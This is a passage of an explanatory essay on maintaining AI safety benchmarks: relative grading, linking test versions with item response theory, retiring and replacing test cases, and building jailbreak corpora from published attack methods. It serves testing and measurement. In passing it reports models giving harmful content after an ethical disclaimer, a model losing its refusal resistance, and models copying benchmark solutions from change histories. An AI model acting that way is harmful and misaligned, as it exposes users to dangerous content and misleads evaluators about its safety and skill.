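Suppose 2% of a system's responses are unsafe, and the responses stay the same over time. Against a 2% reference, its ratio is 1 and its grade is Good. If better small models bring the reference down to 1%, the ratio rises to 2 and the grade drops to Fair. At 0.5%, the ratio is 4 and the grade is Poor. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and regard this as a way of raising expectations.

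Taking the worse of the two scores guarantees that at least two small open models earn Good or better, so the standard is always one that an accessible model has met. It also makes the standard more lenient, possibly by a lot. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, published by MLCommons, the nonprofit that maintains AILuminate, gives the first results. Google's small open model Gemma 2 9b earned Very Good, so it gave at most half as many unsafe responses as the reference. If the best small model alone had set the reference, every system's ratio to the reference would have at least doubled, and a system with a ratio of 1 would have dropped from Good to Fair or Poor.

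The bar for Excellent is fixed at 0.1% while the other boundaries move, which will cause trouble if small open models become very safe. Once the reference falls to 0.2%, Very Good requires 0.1% or less, which already earns Excellent. If the reference falls below about 0.07%, Good disappears as well, and a system that rises just above 0.1% drops from Excellent to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues set the bar well beyond what systems could achieve at the time, so this was a distant problem when they wrote.

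Errors by the judge matter sooner. AILuminate's judge is a group of AI models that the developers tuned to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it raises many false alarms. This bias doesn't cancel when the tested system and the reference are both fairly safe, although Ghosh and colleagues argue that its presence in both scores substantially reduces the effect on grades. Suppose the system is truly unsafe 1% of the time and the reference 0.5%, for a ratio of 2 and a grade of Fair. A judge that catches every unsafe response but also flags 1% of the safe ones would report about 2% and 1.5%. The ratio would be 1.33 and the grade Good. As both systems become safer, false alarms make up a larger share of both scores, and the measured ratio gets closer to 1.

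### Should the standard move?

A company choosing a chatbot has good reason to want a moving standard. If several products fail on 0.5% of cases, one that fails on 2% is a poor choice, even if it would have been excellent two years earlier. Once nearly all systems reach a fixed pass mark, it also stops distinguishing between them and rewarding further improvement. Nobody has a convincing way to derive an acceptable percentage of unsafe answers from first principles, but developers at least know how to achieve the best result of an existing small model.

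The case against a moving standard is that harm depends on what a system does, not on how its rivals behave. MLCommons warns that a good grade indicates low risk relative to today's accessible models and doesn't mean that a system is free of risk. According to garak's documentation, a model can get a great Z-score with a low pass rate if the other models did badly too. A moving standard can also become less strict. If the next generation of small open models were more willing to answer harmful requests and replaced the current one in the comparison, every other system's ratio would improve. If a regulator required a grade of Good, the strictness of that rule would depend on which small models companies release.

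The overall score in garak is a compromise between absolute and relative scoring. For each probe, the scanner converts the pass rate and the Z-score to grades from 1 to 5 and keeps the lower one. A model therefore can't do well on a probe just because the comparison models are weak or the attacks are easy. Its score can still fall when the comparison models improve, so the overall score is unsuitable for tracking a model over time.

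A better solution is to publish the system's raw failure rate, the reference's failure rate and the date beside every relative grade. A buyer can then use the grade, and a researcher who wants to know whether the system changed can compare the raw rates, provided that the test cases and the judge stayed the same. Some comparisons even survive a new reference. When a tester runs a system with and without a filter on the same version of a benchmark, the reference cancels out of the safeguard effect:

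safeguard effect = 1 − (ratio with the filter ÷ ratio without it)

This needs the ratios themselves, because grades are too coarse. In MLCommons' results, Ministral 8B was graded Fair on its own and Good with output moderation. Based on the grades alone, the moderation could have stopped anywhere from almost none to 83% of the unsafe responses.

AILuminate requires anyone who publishes a result to give the version number, and to label results from withdrawn versions "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". This stops a company from advertising a grade that it earned against an easier standard. Scientific papers may still report new results on an old version if they also report results on the newest one. A researcher who runs the same system on both versions can begin to work out how the two scales relate.

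### Linking two versions of a test set

Suppose the bakery's owner replaces all 100 of her attacks with new ones. Last year's chatbot failed on 20% of the old set, and this year's fails on 20% of the new set. She then runs last year's chatbot on the new set, and it fails on 40%, so the failure rate on the new attacks has halved. The two 20% scores don't show this improvement because the new attacks are harder than the old ones.

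A tester can link the old and new scores by running a common model, here last year's chatbot, on both versions of the test set. Another way is to keep some old test cases, called anchor items, in the new version. If 30 of the old attacks stay in the new set, the owner can compare the two chatbots on those 30 and use the result to judge how hard the other 70 are.

Linking would be unnecessary if both versions were random samples from the same large collection of attacks. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its expected score on the wider population of similar questions. Two random samples both estimate the wider score, so a tester can compare them directly, though with a larger margin of error than for scores on a fixed set. Maintainers of safety tests rarely sample this way.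 They add new attacks because the old ones have become too easy for models to resist, so a higher failure rate on the new version may reflect only their choice of attacks.

Models that have taken more than one test can link a long chain of tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) linked 38 benchmarks of ability this way in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using scores from 179 models. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, but enough models had taken several of the same benchmarks to connect them all. They excluded any model that had taken three or fewer. Their method estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, by finding the values that together best predict the known scores.

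The data can't determine the zero point or the unit of such a scale. If a tester adds 5 to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty, the predictions stay the same, because they depend only on the differences. Stretching the scale and flattening the slopes in proportion doesn't change them either. Ho and colleagues settled this by setting the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. When two testers fit their scales separately, the zero points are unrelated, so one model's 2.0 on the first scale can't be compared with another model's 2.0 on the second until the scales are linked.

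Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A new safety test has the opposite problem if nearly every system passes it, because it is hard to estimate how easy the test is from a handful of failures.

### Item response theory

A tester who has results for individual test cases can link versions more precisely with item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing. Exam boards use it to compare students who sat different papers. Two 2026 papers apply a common version, the two-parameter model, to AI safety tests:

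P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

*P* is the probability that a given model responds safely to a given test case. θ (theta) is the model's ability, here meaning its tendency to respond safely. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model responds safely half the time. The discrimination *a* determines how sharply the probability rises around that point, and the constant *e* is about 2.718.

On a case with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 0 responds safely 12% of the time, a model at 1 does so 50% of the time, and a model at 2 does so 88% of the time. If the discrimination were 0.5, the figures would be 38%, 50% and 62%, and the case would separate the models much less.

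The same model gives a formula for how much a case adds to a tester's knowledge of a system's ability:

information = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

A case provides less information as models' ability rises above its difficulty. The case with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information about a model whose ability equals the case's difficulty, but only about 0.01 units about a model with an ability of 4, which responds safely 99.8% of the time. A tester would need about 100 such cases to learn as much about that model as one well-matched case would provide.

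To link two versions, a tester compares the difficulties of the anchor items on the two scales. If three anchors have difficulties of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on the old scale and −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on the new one, each anchor is one unit lower on the new scale, so an old ability of 2 corresponds to a new ability of 1. If the spread of the anchors' difficulties also differs, the tester has to stretch one scale before shifting it.

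*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted an item response model to results from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The paper notes that ability estimates stay on a common scale even when different models answer different test cases, which linking requires. It also found that the eight benchmarks measure several qualities rather than a single one called safety. One underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between models, while three, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

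Models that did well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, tended to do badly on a test of harmless requests that sound harmful. So even if a maintainer links ten years of harmful-request tests perfectly, rising scores may show only that models refuse more requests of every kind. A corpus that measures several kinds of behaviour needs a separate scale for each.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) suggests that item response theory can separate models whose raw scores are nearly perfect. On a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The paper's example compares two models with raw scores of 95.7% and 99.9%, or 43 unsafe responses against one. That difference is real, but the method may not fully solve saturation, because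 near the top of the scale a single changed response or a mistake by the judge could greatly change a model's estimated ability.

Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating a test case's difficulty and discrimination as permanent properties of the case, which matters a great deal for linking. Both values describe how the case behaved with the models they tested. They can be unstable even within one group of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and fitted each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 cases that discriminated best in the first half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second. A technique that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

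When the estimates hold up, they can show changes that are hard to see in an average. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to compare generations of models on biology tasks that could help with either medicine or weapons. Many tasks no longer gave useful information, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real risks. An average over all the tasks would have understated those gains because it would have included many results that had hardly changed.

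### Why old anchors mislead

An exam board can reuse a question as an anchor because it can keep the question secret and because students don't pass on fixes for their weaknesses to one another. AI developers pass on something similar to those fixes when they train new models to resist known attacks. Anchor items are by definition among the oldest cases in a corpus, so they have had the most time to leak and developers have had the most time to patch them.

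Besides adding noise, a patched anchor makes newer models look safer than they are. Suppose the bakery's owner keeps ten attacks as anchors, and last year's chatbot failed each of them half the time. The supplier patches the chatbot against four of these attacks and changes nothing else. The new chatbot never fails on those four and still fails on the other six half the time, so its average failure rate on the anchors is 30%. It also fails half the time on the owner's 90 new attacks, which are in fact no harder than the old ones.

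A linking method that uses all ten anchors will treat the fall from 50% to 30% as a general improvement. Since the chatbot still fails on half of the new attacks, this implies that they are harder. With equal discriminations, the two-parameter formula implies that last year's chatbot would have failed on 70% of them. The owner would then wrongly report that the failure rate had fallen from 70% to 50%.

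The maintainer of a safety corpus can look for bad anchors by checking whether some have changed much more than others. Researchers have developed this kind of check for comparisons between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses as anchors the quarter of test questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. The anchors put each language on the English scale, and a statistical test then looks for other questions whose difficulty has shifted. The maintainer could do the same with years in place of languages.

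This approach is circular, because a tester has to pick stable anchors before having a common scale for measuring stability. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examines the problem with simulated data, in which the researchers know which prompts behave the same in every language. They made between 10% and 50% of the prompts behave differently and counted how many of these were among the 40 chosen anchors. Half may be a sensible upper limit for languages, but developers may have patched well over half of an old set of attacks. If the supplier had patched eight of the owner's ten anchors, the two unpatched ones would have looked like the anomalies. And if general hardening and patches lower every anchor's failure rate by the same amount, a tester can't detect the drop by comparing the anchors with one another.

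Anchors eventually become unusable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to remove the test cases on which every model got the same result, because such cases give no information about differences between the models. An attack that no longer works on any current model has no measurable difficulty on the new scale, so it can't link that scale to the old one.

A common model avoids the risk of patches, because a saved copy of last year's chatbot stays as vulnerable as it was. In the example, running that copy on the 90 new attacks would give a failure rate of 50%, not the 70% that the anchors implied, and the owner would see her mistake. But providers withdraw old versions of closed models, so the copy may no longer exist when a tester needs it. Choosing the new attacks because they beat the common model would also bias the link.

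Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) combine anchors with a panel of nine reference models in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. They ran each test case 40 times on each reference model and kept a case if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. The results set the difficulty of each case. They then test a new model on the existing cases. If the model's ability lies outside the range those cases cover, a search program looks for new cases that the model passes about half the time. The researchers run the new cases on the original nine models to place them on the old scale.

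This design is appealing because the link rests on models that don't change and the scale grows only when it has to. But it works only if future models aren't too far ahead of the panel, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this for the original cases. Searching for harder cases helps only up to a point. If a new model passes a case half the time, a reference model three units below it would pass about twice in 40 tries. A reference model five units below would average 0.3 passes in 40 tries, so most such models would never pass, and the panel's results would show only that the case is very hard. The maintainers would have to add stronger models to the panel while the old and new members still overlap in ability.

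Wang and colleagues also assume that all cases discriminate equally, because this makes difficulties easier to compare between groups of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested that assumption on their eight benchmarks and rejected it on all of them. The simpler model may still be good enough to rank systems, but a maintainer who wants to report how much safety changed over several versions should check whether a model that lets discrimination vary gives a similar answer.

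### Baselines without refusal training

Linking relates this year's results to last year's, but it doesn't give the bakery's owner more working attacks to test her filter with. She could get more by running her old attacks on a helpful-only version of the new chatbot. Suppose 90 of the 100 work on that version with the filter off and 9 work with it on. She would then estimate that the filter stops 90% of the attacks that work without it, based on 90 attacks instead of four.

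Many of the attacks would also work on an old model without much hardening, but that model might not be capable enough to follow newer ones. A helpful-only version of the current model has roughly the same abilities as the current model. The developer has to make a new helpful-only version for each generation, so the baseline changes every time, but it changes along with the model being tested.

The 90% measures how well the filter works when the model's own refusals have failed. In the deployed chatbot, the filter can stop at most the four attacks that still get past those refusals. The 90% matters most if a new version loses much of its own resistance, as SecureBio found with an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. But the 90% may be somewhat too high, because a helpful-only model tends to answer plainly and at length. An output filter can probably recognise such answers more easily than the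 partial or disguised ones that a jailbreak gets from a hardened model.

Outsiders rarely get a helpful-only version of a closed model, but they can make one from an open-weight model by training it further until it stops refusing. This training may change other behaviour, so the tester should confirm that the model still performs normally on harmless tasks.

Ghosh and colleagues used a simpler method in AILuminate. They included OLMo, an open model from a nonprofit, as a control because it was older than the other systems and its developers had done less to make it safe. In MLCommons' first results, it was the only one of 15 systems graded Poor. Because its weights are public, a tester can run the same model on every later version of a benchmark. If OLMo begins to pass, the most likely explanations are that the new cases are too easy, that the judge has changed or that OLMo can't interpret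 the requests.

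## Retiring test cases and replacing them

Ninety-six of the bakery owner's 100 attacks no longer work on the retrained chatbot, even with the filter off. She pays for every run, so she has to decide what to do with them. Retiring a test case means removing it from the scored set under a stated rule but keeping its record, so anyone can later see what it was and when and why it was removed.

Few maintainers seem to have such a rule. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, and only one of them regularly updated his. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. One had meant to, but he never learned whether anybody was using his benchmark. Another couldn't easily get the new data that an update would need. Five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and social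 media, can't represent the whole field. But Li and colleagues point out that benchmarks have nothing like the version numbers and deprecation notices that software libraries have, and that researchers keep citing benchmarks long after conditions have changed.

### Reasons to retire a case

The most familiar reason to retire a test case is that it no longer separates systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) advises builders to write revision and retirement procedures when they design a benchmark, and to apply them once the leading systems become statistically indistinguishable. For a single case, a common measure of separation is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that respond safely. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the models respond safely, and zero when they all get the same result.

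This measure gives the same value to a case that every model passes and a case that every model fails. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested whether models would leak personal details from confidential documents. When asked to reword a patient record, the models leaked the details 93.9% of the time on average. Nearly every model fails these cases, so they separate models poorly. A rule based on separation alone would retire them early, even though they expose one of the worst weaknesses in the test. A sensible rule would therefore retire a case for poor separation only if every model passes it.

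When every model fails a case, someone should read the responses to check whether the case is broken. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that when a leading model fails every one of many tries at a task, the task is usually broken. If the responses really are unsafe, the case should stay.

Whether "every model" passes a test case also depends on which models the maintainer counts. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, selected questions of suitable difficulty for a group of models fixed on 24 August 2026. Seven weeks later the questions were too easy for the strongest models, but scores across 108 models still ranged from 0% to 91.6%. A safety test case that can't distinguish between the leading systems may still distinguish between the small models that many companies use. The benchmark includes a difficulty rating for each question,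 so users can choose a harder or easier subset without anyone deleting the rest.

A leak is another reason to retire a test case. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed said a prompt is valid only until its author shares it, and he estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes. If a chatbot resists a published attack, the pass is weak evidence of safety, because the developer may have trained it on that exact wording. If the attack still works, the failure is real, and it is more urgent than before because anyone can copy the attack. Testers should therefore remove leaked cases from the scored average but keep running them.

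Raters may disagree about a test case because its prompt is badly worded or because they have different views of what is harmful. Bad wording seems the easiest reason to defend for retiring a case, since a prompt's score is partly noise if two careful readers interpret it differently. Disagreement about harm is harder to resolve. An interviewee who works on mental health said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, and he held repeated training sessions and several rounds of annotation to reach acceptable agreement. Another interviewee saw such disagreement as information, since people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes. A maintainer who drops every disputed case will be left with the obvious ones, which models are most likely to have learned to refuse already. To tell the two problems apart, the maintainer can rewrite the prompt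 and ask the raters again, keeping the new wording if they now agree. If they still disagree, the maintainer can keep the case and report how the raters split.

This reason is also easy to abuse, even by accident, because people look for faults in the cases that their own system fails. Suppose the bakery's chatbot fails 20 of 100 cases, but five of the 100 have scoring rules that count a safe reply as unsafe, and another five have rules that count an unsafe reply as safe. The errors cancel out, so the 20% failure rate is correct. If the owner examines only the failures, she will retire the first five faulty cases, and the failure rate will drop to 15 in 95, or about 16%. She can avoid this by checking a random sample of the passes just as carefully.

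When a policy changes, a test case often needs a new scoring rule rather than retirement. If a new law required bakeries to disclose cardamom to customers with allergies, refusing to name the ingredient would become the wrong answer. The owner could keep the prompt, reverse the scoring rule from the date the law took effect, and rescore the responses she had saved.

Deciding whether to retire a case is harder when the company being tested writes the policy. OpenAI's policy of allowing translations of hateful text, which explained GPT-5.5's lower score, may well be right. But if a company relaxes a policy and then retires the cases that the new policy permits, its published scores will show no change, even though the system now does things it used to refuse. An outside tester should keep those cases and list them separately, with the date the company began permitting the behaviour.

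Finally, an automated judge may be unable to score a case reliably. MLCommons argues that such prompts often test the most important boundaries, and that benchmark builders usually either accept the noisy scores or leave the prompts out without saying so. Deniz and colleagues found that the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 model responded safely to 93.8% of their harmful prompts, while the 27-billion-parameter version did so for only 85.5%. When they read responses from a separate set of attacks, they found that the larger model would often open with an ethical disclaimer and then give the harmful content in full. Judges could easily disagree about such a reply. If the maintainer retired every case on which they disagreed, this weakness would disappear from the results. It would be better to improve the judge or have a person score these cases.

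### Regression sets

The owner's 96 failed attacks can still be useful in a regression set, a collection of old cases that a tester reruns to check that fixed vulnerabilities have not returned. Anthropic describes the same division for its agent tests, where tests of what an agent can do should start with a low pass rate and regression tests should have a pass rate near 100%. Cases can "graduate" from the first group to the second once the agent reliably passes them.

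The owner should report each failure on a regression set, not just the pass rate. If the chatbot resists 95 of the 96 old attacks, the pass rate is 99%, but one old attack may work again. She should investigate the failed response and leave the set out of her overall failure rate.

Chance can make a retest miss a working attack or wrongly suggest that a hole has reopened. An attack that works 5% of the time will usually fail on a single run, and the owner would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. In a set of 1,000 attacks that each have a one in a thousand chance of working, at least one will work in about 63% of runs, even if the model never changes. Before reporting that a hole has reopened, a tester should repeat the attack many times and compare its success rate with past rates, which is possible only if the record of the retired case includes them.

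Regression sets also keep growing, so their maintainers will want to shorten them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cut several safety benchmarks by 97% to 99% and could still reproduce the full scores, but they warn that this doesn't show the same cases will remain informative about future models. Such methods also suit regression sets poorly, because they favour cases on which current models differ, and current models agree on most regression cases. Running a random tenth of the set after each minor update and all of it before a major release would probably be safer.

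### How retirement bends a trend

Retiring cases for a good reason can still make a published trend misleading. Suppose an old model responds safely to 60 of 100 cases and a new model to 80. Both models pass 50 of the cases, only the old model passes another 10, only the new model passes another 30, and neither passes the last 10. The maintainer then retires the 50 cases that both models pass.

| Test set | Old model | New model |
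|---|---|---|
| All 100 cases | 60% | 80% |
| The 50 cases left after retirement | 20% | 60% |

The maintainer published a score of 60% for the old model last year, using all 100 cases, and publishes 60% for the new model this year, using the remaining 50. A graph of the published scores is flat, although the new model does better than the old one on both the full 100 cases and the remaining 50. If the maintainer also replaces the retired cases with harder ones, the published score could fall.

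The two rows also differ in the size of the improvement, which is 20 points in the first and 40 in the second. Both figures are correct, but the gap in pass rates depends on how many easy cases the maintainer chose to include. The old model fails 40 cases and the new one fails 20 whether or not the easy cases are included, so the new model has half as many failures on both sets. This comparison works because neither model failed any of the retired cases, and it stops working if the maintainer also retires cases that one of them failed.

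Removing every case that the newest model passes does more damage. In the example, this would leave the 20 cases that the new model fails. The old model passes 10 of those, so it would score 50% and the new model 0%, which reverses their order. This is the same selection effect that appears when a tester collects attacks because they worked on one model.

The maintainer can prevent most of the confusion by publishing the new model's score on both sets when the change is made, here 80% and 60%, and by breaking the line on the graph at that point. If the maintainer kept the old model's result for every case, its score on the shorter set is easy to calculate, even if nobody can run the model any more. From the overall score of 60% alone, nobody could work out that the old model passed 10 of the remaining 50 cases.

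### A replacement that also failed

A tester can also retire a whole test, as OpenAI did in February 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. The model has to fix real problems in open-source software, and hidden tests then check its code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults, most often hidden tests that rejected correct solutions. Those faulty tasks make up about 82 of the test's 500, so a model with no prior knowledge of the tasks would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The leading models had also seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

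OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken as well, and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

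The second audit is especially useful to safety maintainers because it found faults in both directions, including hidden tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. A replacement needs this kind of audit before anyone relies on it, and its scores start a new series. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, notes that the successors to saturated tests serve different goals and can't share one fixed scale of difficulty.

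### MLCommons' plan for continuous replacement

Replacing a few cases at a time avoids some of these problems. In April 2026 MLCommons announced the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, which takes this approach for its AILuminate benchmark. The system is meant to retire each prompt based on statistics about it rather than on a fixed schedule. Warning signs include a prompt that separates systems less well than it used to, one that nearly every system passes, and a group of prompts whose results have begun to rise and fall together, which suggests that some are redundant. The measurements come largely from item response theory.

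When a prompt is retired, one from a reserve set can replace it. The system then recalculates how well the whole set covers AILuminate's 12 hazard categories, its range of difficulty, and its variety of language. If a category now has too few prompts, the instructions for writing the next batch include filling that gap.

Without this rebalancing, retiring prompts can change a chatbot's failure rate even when the chatbot stays the same. Suppose a chatbot fails 10 of 100 prompts about fraud and 1 of 100 about self-harm, for an overall failure rate of 5.5%. If the benchmark's maintainers retire 80 self-harm prompts because every system passes them, and don't replace them, the same chatbot fails 11 of 120, or 9.2%. Only 20 prompts would also remain for detecting a decline in how systems handle self-harm.

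MLCommons plans to keep a provenance record for each prompt, showing who wrote it, when, how and why it was included. Outsiders can't inspect the private prompts, so this record should make it harder for anyone to bias the benchmark without leaving evidence. MLCommons also intends to send prompts that the automated judge can't score confidently to qualified human reviewers, and to report what share of the set people have checked. It plans to widen authorship beyond hired suppliers to include staff, volunteers from member organisations and members of the public who pass a qualification process.

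Much of this was still a plan when MLCommons announced it. AILuminate already had private administration and reserve sets and 24,000 human-written prompts, and MLCommons had relationships with AI system providers. MLCommons said it was building the first working parts of the new system during 2026 and that a technical paper would follow. There seems to be no public report yet of a completed rotation, so outsiders can't tell whether the statistics pick the right prompts to retire. MLCommons also didn't say in the announcement how the rule will apply to prompts that every system fails.

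### Building a new corpus from existing attacks

Other researchers have automated the writing of test cases, so that a maintainer can replace a whole corpus at once. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) starts with 200 plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench. A program applies eight published attack methods to these requests, four for single messages and four for longer conversations. It uses four small open models as practice targets, called the development models: two from Meta's Llama family and one each from the Gemma and OLMo families. This produces a large pool of candidate prompts.

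The simplest way to select test cases is to count how many of the four development models fail each candidate and keep the 500 with the highest counts. The researchers then run those 500 on other models that were not used to build the set.

| How the 500 single-message prompts were picked | Average ASR | Pairs of models clearly separated | Original requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
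| Highest counts overall | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |

These averages come from ten models. The first method gives the strongest attacks, but they succeed on so many models that the differences between models shrink, and the method drops more than a fifth of the original requests. Going through the requests in turn restores the coverage of requests and most of the differences between models. Someone testing a filter wants many attacks that work without it, and 500 prompts with an 81.8% success rate supply about 409, compared with about 266 from a random pick. Someone comparing models may prefer the random pick.

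In a wider test with 13 held-out models, ten had a higher attack success rate than the development models' average. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues write that the rate exceeded 60% for all 13, including OpenAI's o1, but another of their tables lists just 7% for Llama 3 8B RR, an evaluation model with extra training against jailbreaks. As in CAISI's competition, attacks that work on ordinary models may transfer badly to a hardened one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 81.8% is not a forecast for current systems.

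### Rewriting a corpus as laws change

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) regenerates a corpus to keep up with new government policies. Its predecessor, AIR-BENCH 2024, sorted risks into 314 narrow categories taken from the government and company policies of the time. The researchers' software searches 16 government and policy sources, extracts clauses that describe a testable harm, and either matches each clause to an existing category or proposes a new one. People then review the results. The first run added 21 categories, covering harms such as the theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks, for a total of 335.

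A language model then writes new prompts for every category, old and new. A stronger model criticises each draft for clarity and realism, and the first model revises it. Further steps add a version that appeals to authority and translate the prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Unlike the method of Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, this process doesn't select prompts by whether they broke a model.

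The comparison covered 14 models, with a refusal scored as 1, a partial or evasive answer as 0.5 and full compliance as 0. The average score on English prompts was 0.06 lower on the new set than on the 2024 set, with GPT-5.4-mini as the only judge for both. The new set is therefore somewhat harder for the models, at least by that judge's scoring. Some of the difference may come from the 21 added categories, which count towards the new scores but not the old ones.

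GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both versions. In the new test, moderation software at the providers' interfaces blocked every prompt before it reached the models. This reflects well on the filters, but it doesn't show how the models would have responded or how many harmless requests the filters would have blocked, which the researchers didn't test. Without these two models, the average drop is 0.07.

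Any maintainer who sends thousands of harmful prompts risks being blocked automatically. MLCommons uses agreements with providers that authorise its tests, so that the providers' abuse-detection systems don't interfere. This is a reasonable solution if the agreement only stops the provider from suspending the tester's account. If the provider also turns off filters that protect the public product, the tester is measuring a different system and should report that.

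### Is a regenerated corpus still the same test?

A regenerated corpus should at least rank the same models in roughly the same order as the original did. Researchers often measure this with Kendall's τ (tau), the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. The share of pairs that swap is therefore (1 − τ)/2.

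*SSP-Bench*, Deniz and colleagues' framework, generates new prompts from outside material, such as a public database of AI incidents for its safety test, and selects those that best distinguish between models. The table below converts its published τ values, and one from *Jailbreak Distillation*, into the share of model pairs that swap order. The AIR-BENCH figure comes from counting swaps among the 12 models whose prompts passed moderation.

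| Rankings compared | Pairs of models that swap order |
|---|---|
| SSP-Bench safety test, independent runs of the same method | 3% |
| Jailbreak Distillation, original set and a new set with none of its prompts | 9% |
| SSP-Bench and seven older refusal tests | 17% |
| AIR-BENCH 2024 and AIR-BENCH Live | 23% |
| SSP-Bench and an older overall safety score | 51% |

When researchers repeat the same method with new prompts, the models' ranking hardly changes, but it changes more when they also change the method. Some of the AIR-BENCH rank changes are probably noise, since many of the models are only 0.01 apart, but others are large. The Chinese model Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and from second to seventh among the 12 models. The higher score may have depended on the style of the 2024 prompts, or the new prompts may be unusually effective against that model, and the two scores alone aren't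 enough to tell which.

The last row of the table has a more specific cause. The older safety score averaged nine tests, but Deniz and colleagues found that only seven of them measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two measured whether its output contained harmful language, and models that did well on those two tended to do worse on the new prompts. When all nine tests were averaged, the old and new rankings were unrelated. The new corpus tests only refusal, so it does not replace that average. A maintainer should therefore compare a new corpus with the parts of the old one that measure the same behaviour.

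Replacing a test usually changes models' scores, even when their ranking stays the same. Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.8% on the old average and 51.7% on the new safety test, while Qwen 3.5 27B went from 85.6% to 99.1%. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, changing only the selection step, with the same requests, attack methods and models, moved the average attack success rate by almost 29 points. A buyer can use a regenerated corpus to compare how well two current systems resist attacks. To measure how much either has improved since the last version, a tester still needs anchor items or a common model run on both the old and new tests.

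### When some models choose the prompts for others

A test set built from attacks that worked on Llama models might be biased against other Llama models. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues checked for this by removing one model family at a time from the development models and rebuilding the set. The attack success rate against Llama 3.1 70B fell from 93.8% to 93.6% without Llama, and the rate against Gemma 2 27B fell from 90.2% to 88.6% without Gemma. They found no evidence of significant bias, and changes this small could easily be due to chance with 500 prompts.

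The check has a weakness, though. All four models tested did slightly better once their relatives were gone, which is what bias would produce, but three of them had rates of about 90% or more. Almost every attack worked on those three, so bias would be hard to detect. The rate for the fourth, the hardened Llama 3 8B RR, fell from 7.0% to 5.6%, a difference of only seven prompts but a fifth of the successful attacks. Bias would matter most for models with low failure rates, and one example isn't enough to rule it out.

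Deniz and colleagues separate the roles more strictly. One group of models guides the generation of prompts, a second provides the results used to choose the final set, and a third, which includes the leading commercial systems, takes the finished test. When they replaced the three small open models in the first group with three commercial ones, τ between the two final rankings was 0.928, so fewer than 4% of pairs changed order. This suggests that the ranking depends little on which models are in the first group. But the experiment did not vary the second group, whose results determine which prompts enter the test.

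Their other experiments suggest that a maintainer could do without much of this selection. Sets picked at random from their pool of safety prompts ranked models almost as consistently as the carefully selected set, with a stability score of 0.945 compared with 0.966 on a scale from 0 to 1. Selection mainly helped to separate the models' scores. With it, 94% of model pairs differed by more than one percentage point, compared with 85% without it. A maintainer who worries about bias could publish results for both the selected set and a random sample of the pool. If a model's score drops much more than its rivals' scores between the random sample and the selected set, the choice of prompts is a likely cause.

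A random sample can't correct for attacks that never entered the pool. A method that favors attacks that succeed against small development models will tend to discard those that only more capable models can understand, such as requests in a difficult cipher. Adding a stronger model to the development group would help, as long as the selection rule keeps some prompts that work only on that model. A rule that counts how many models each prompt works on would rank such prompts near the bottom.

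## Contamination: when a model has met the test before

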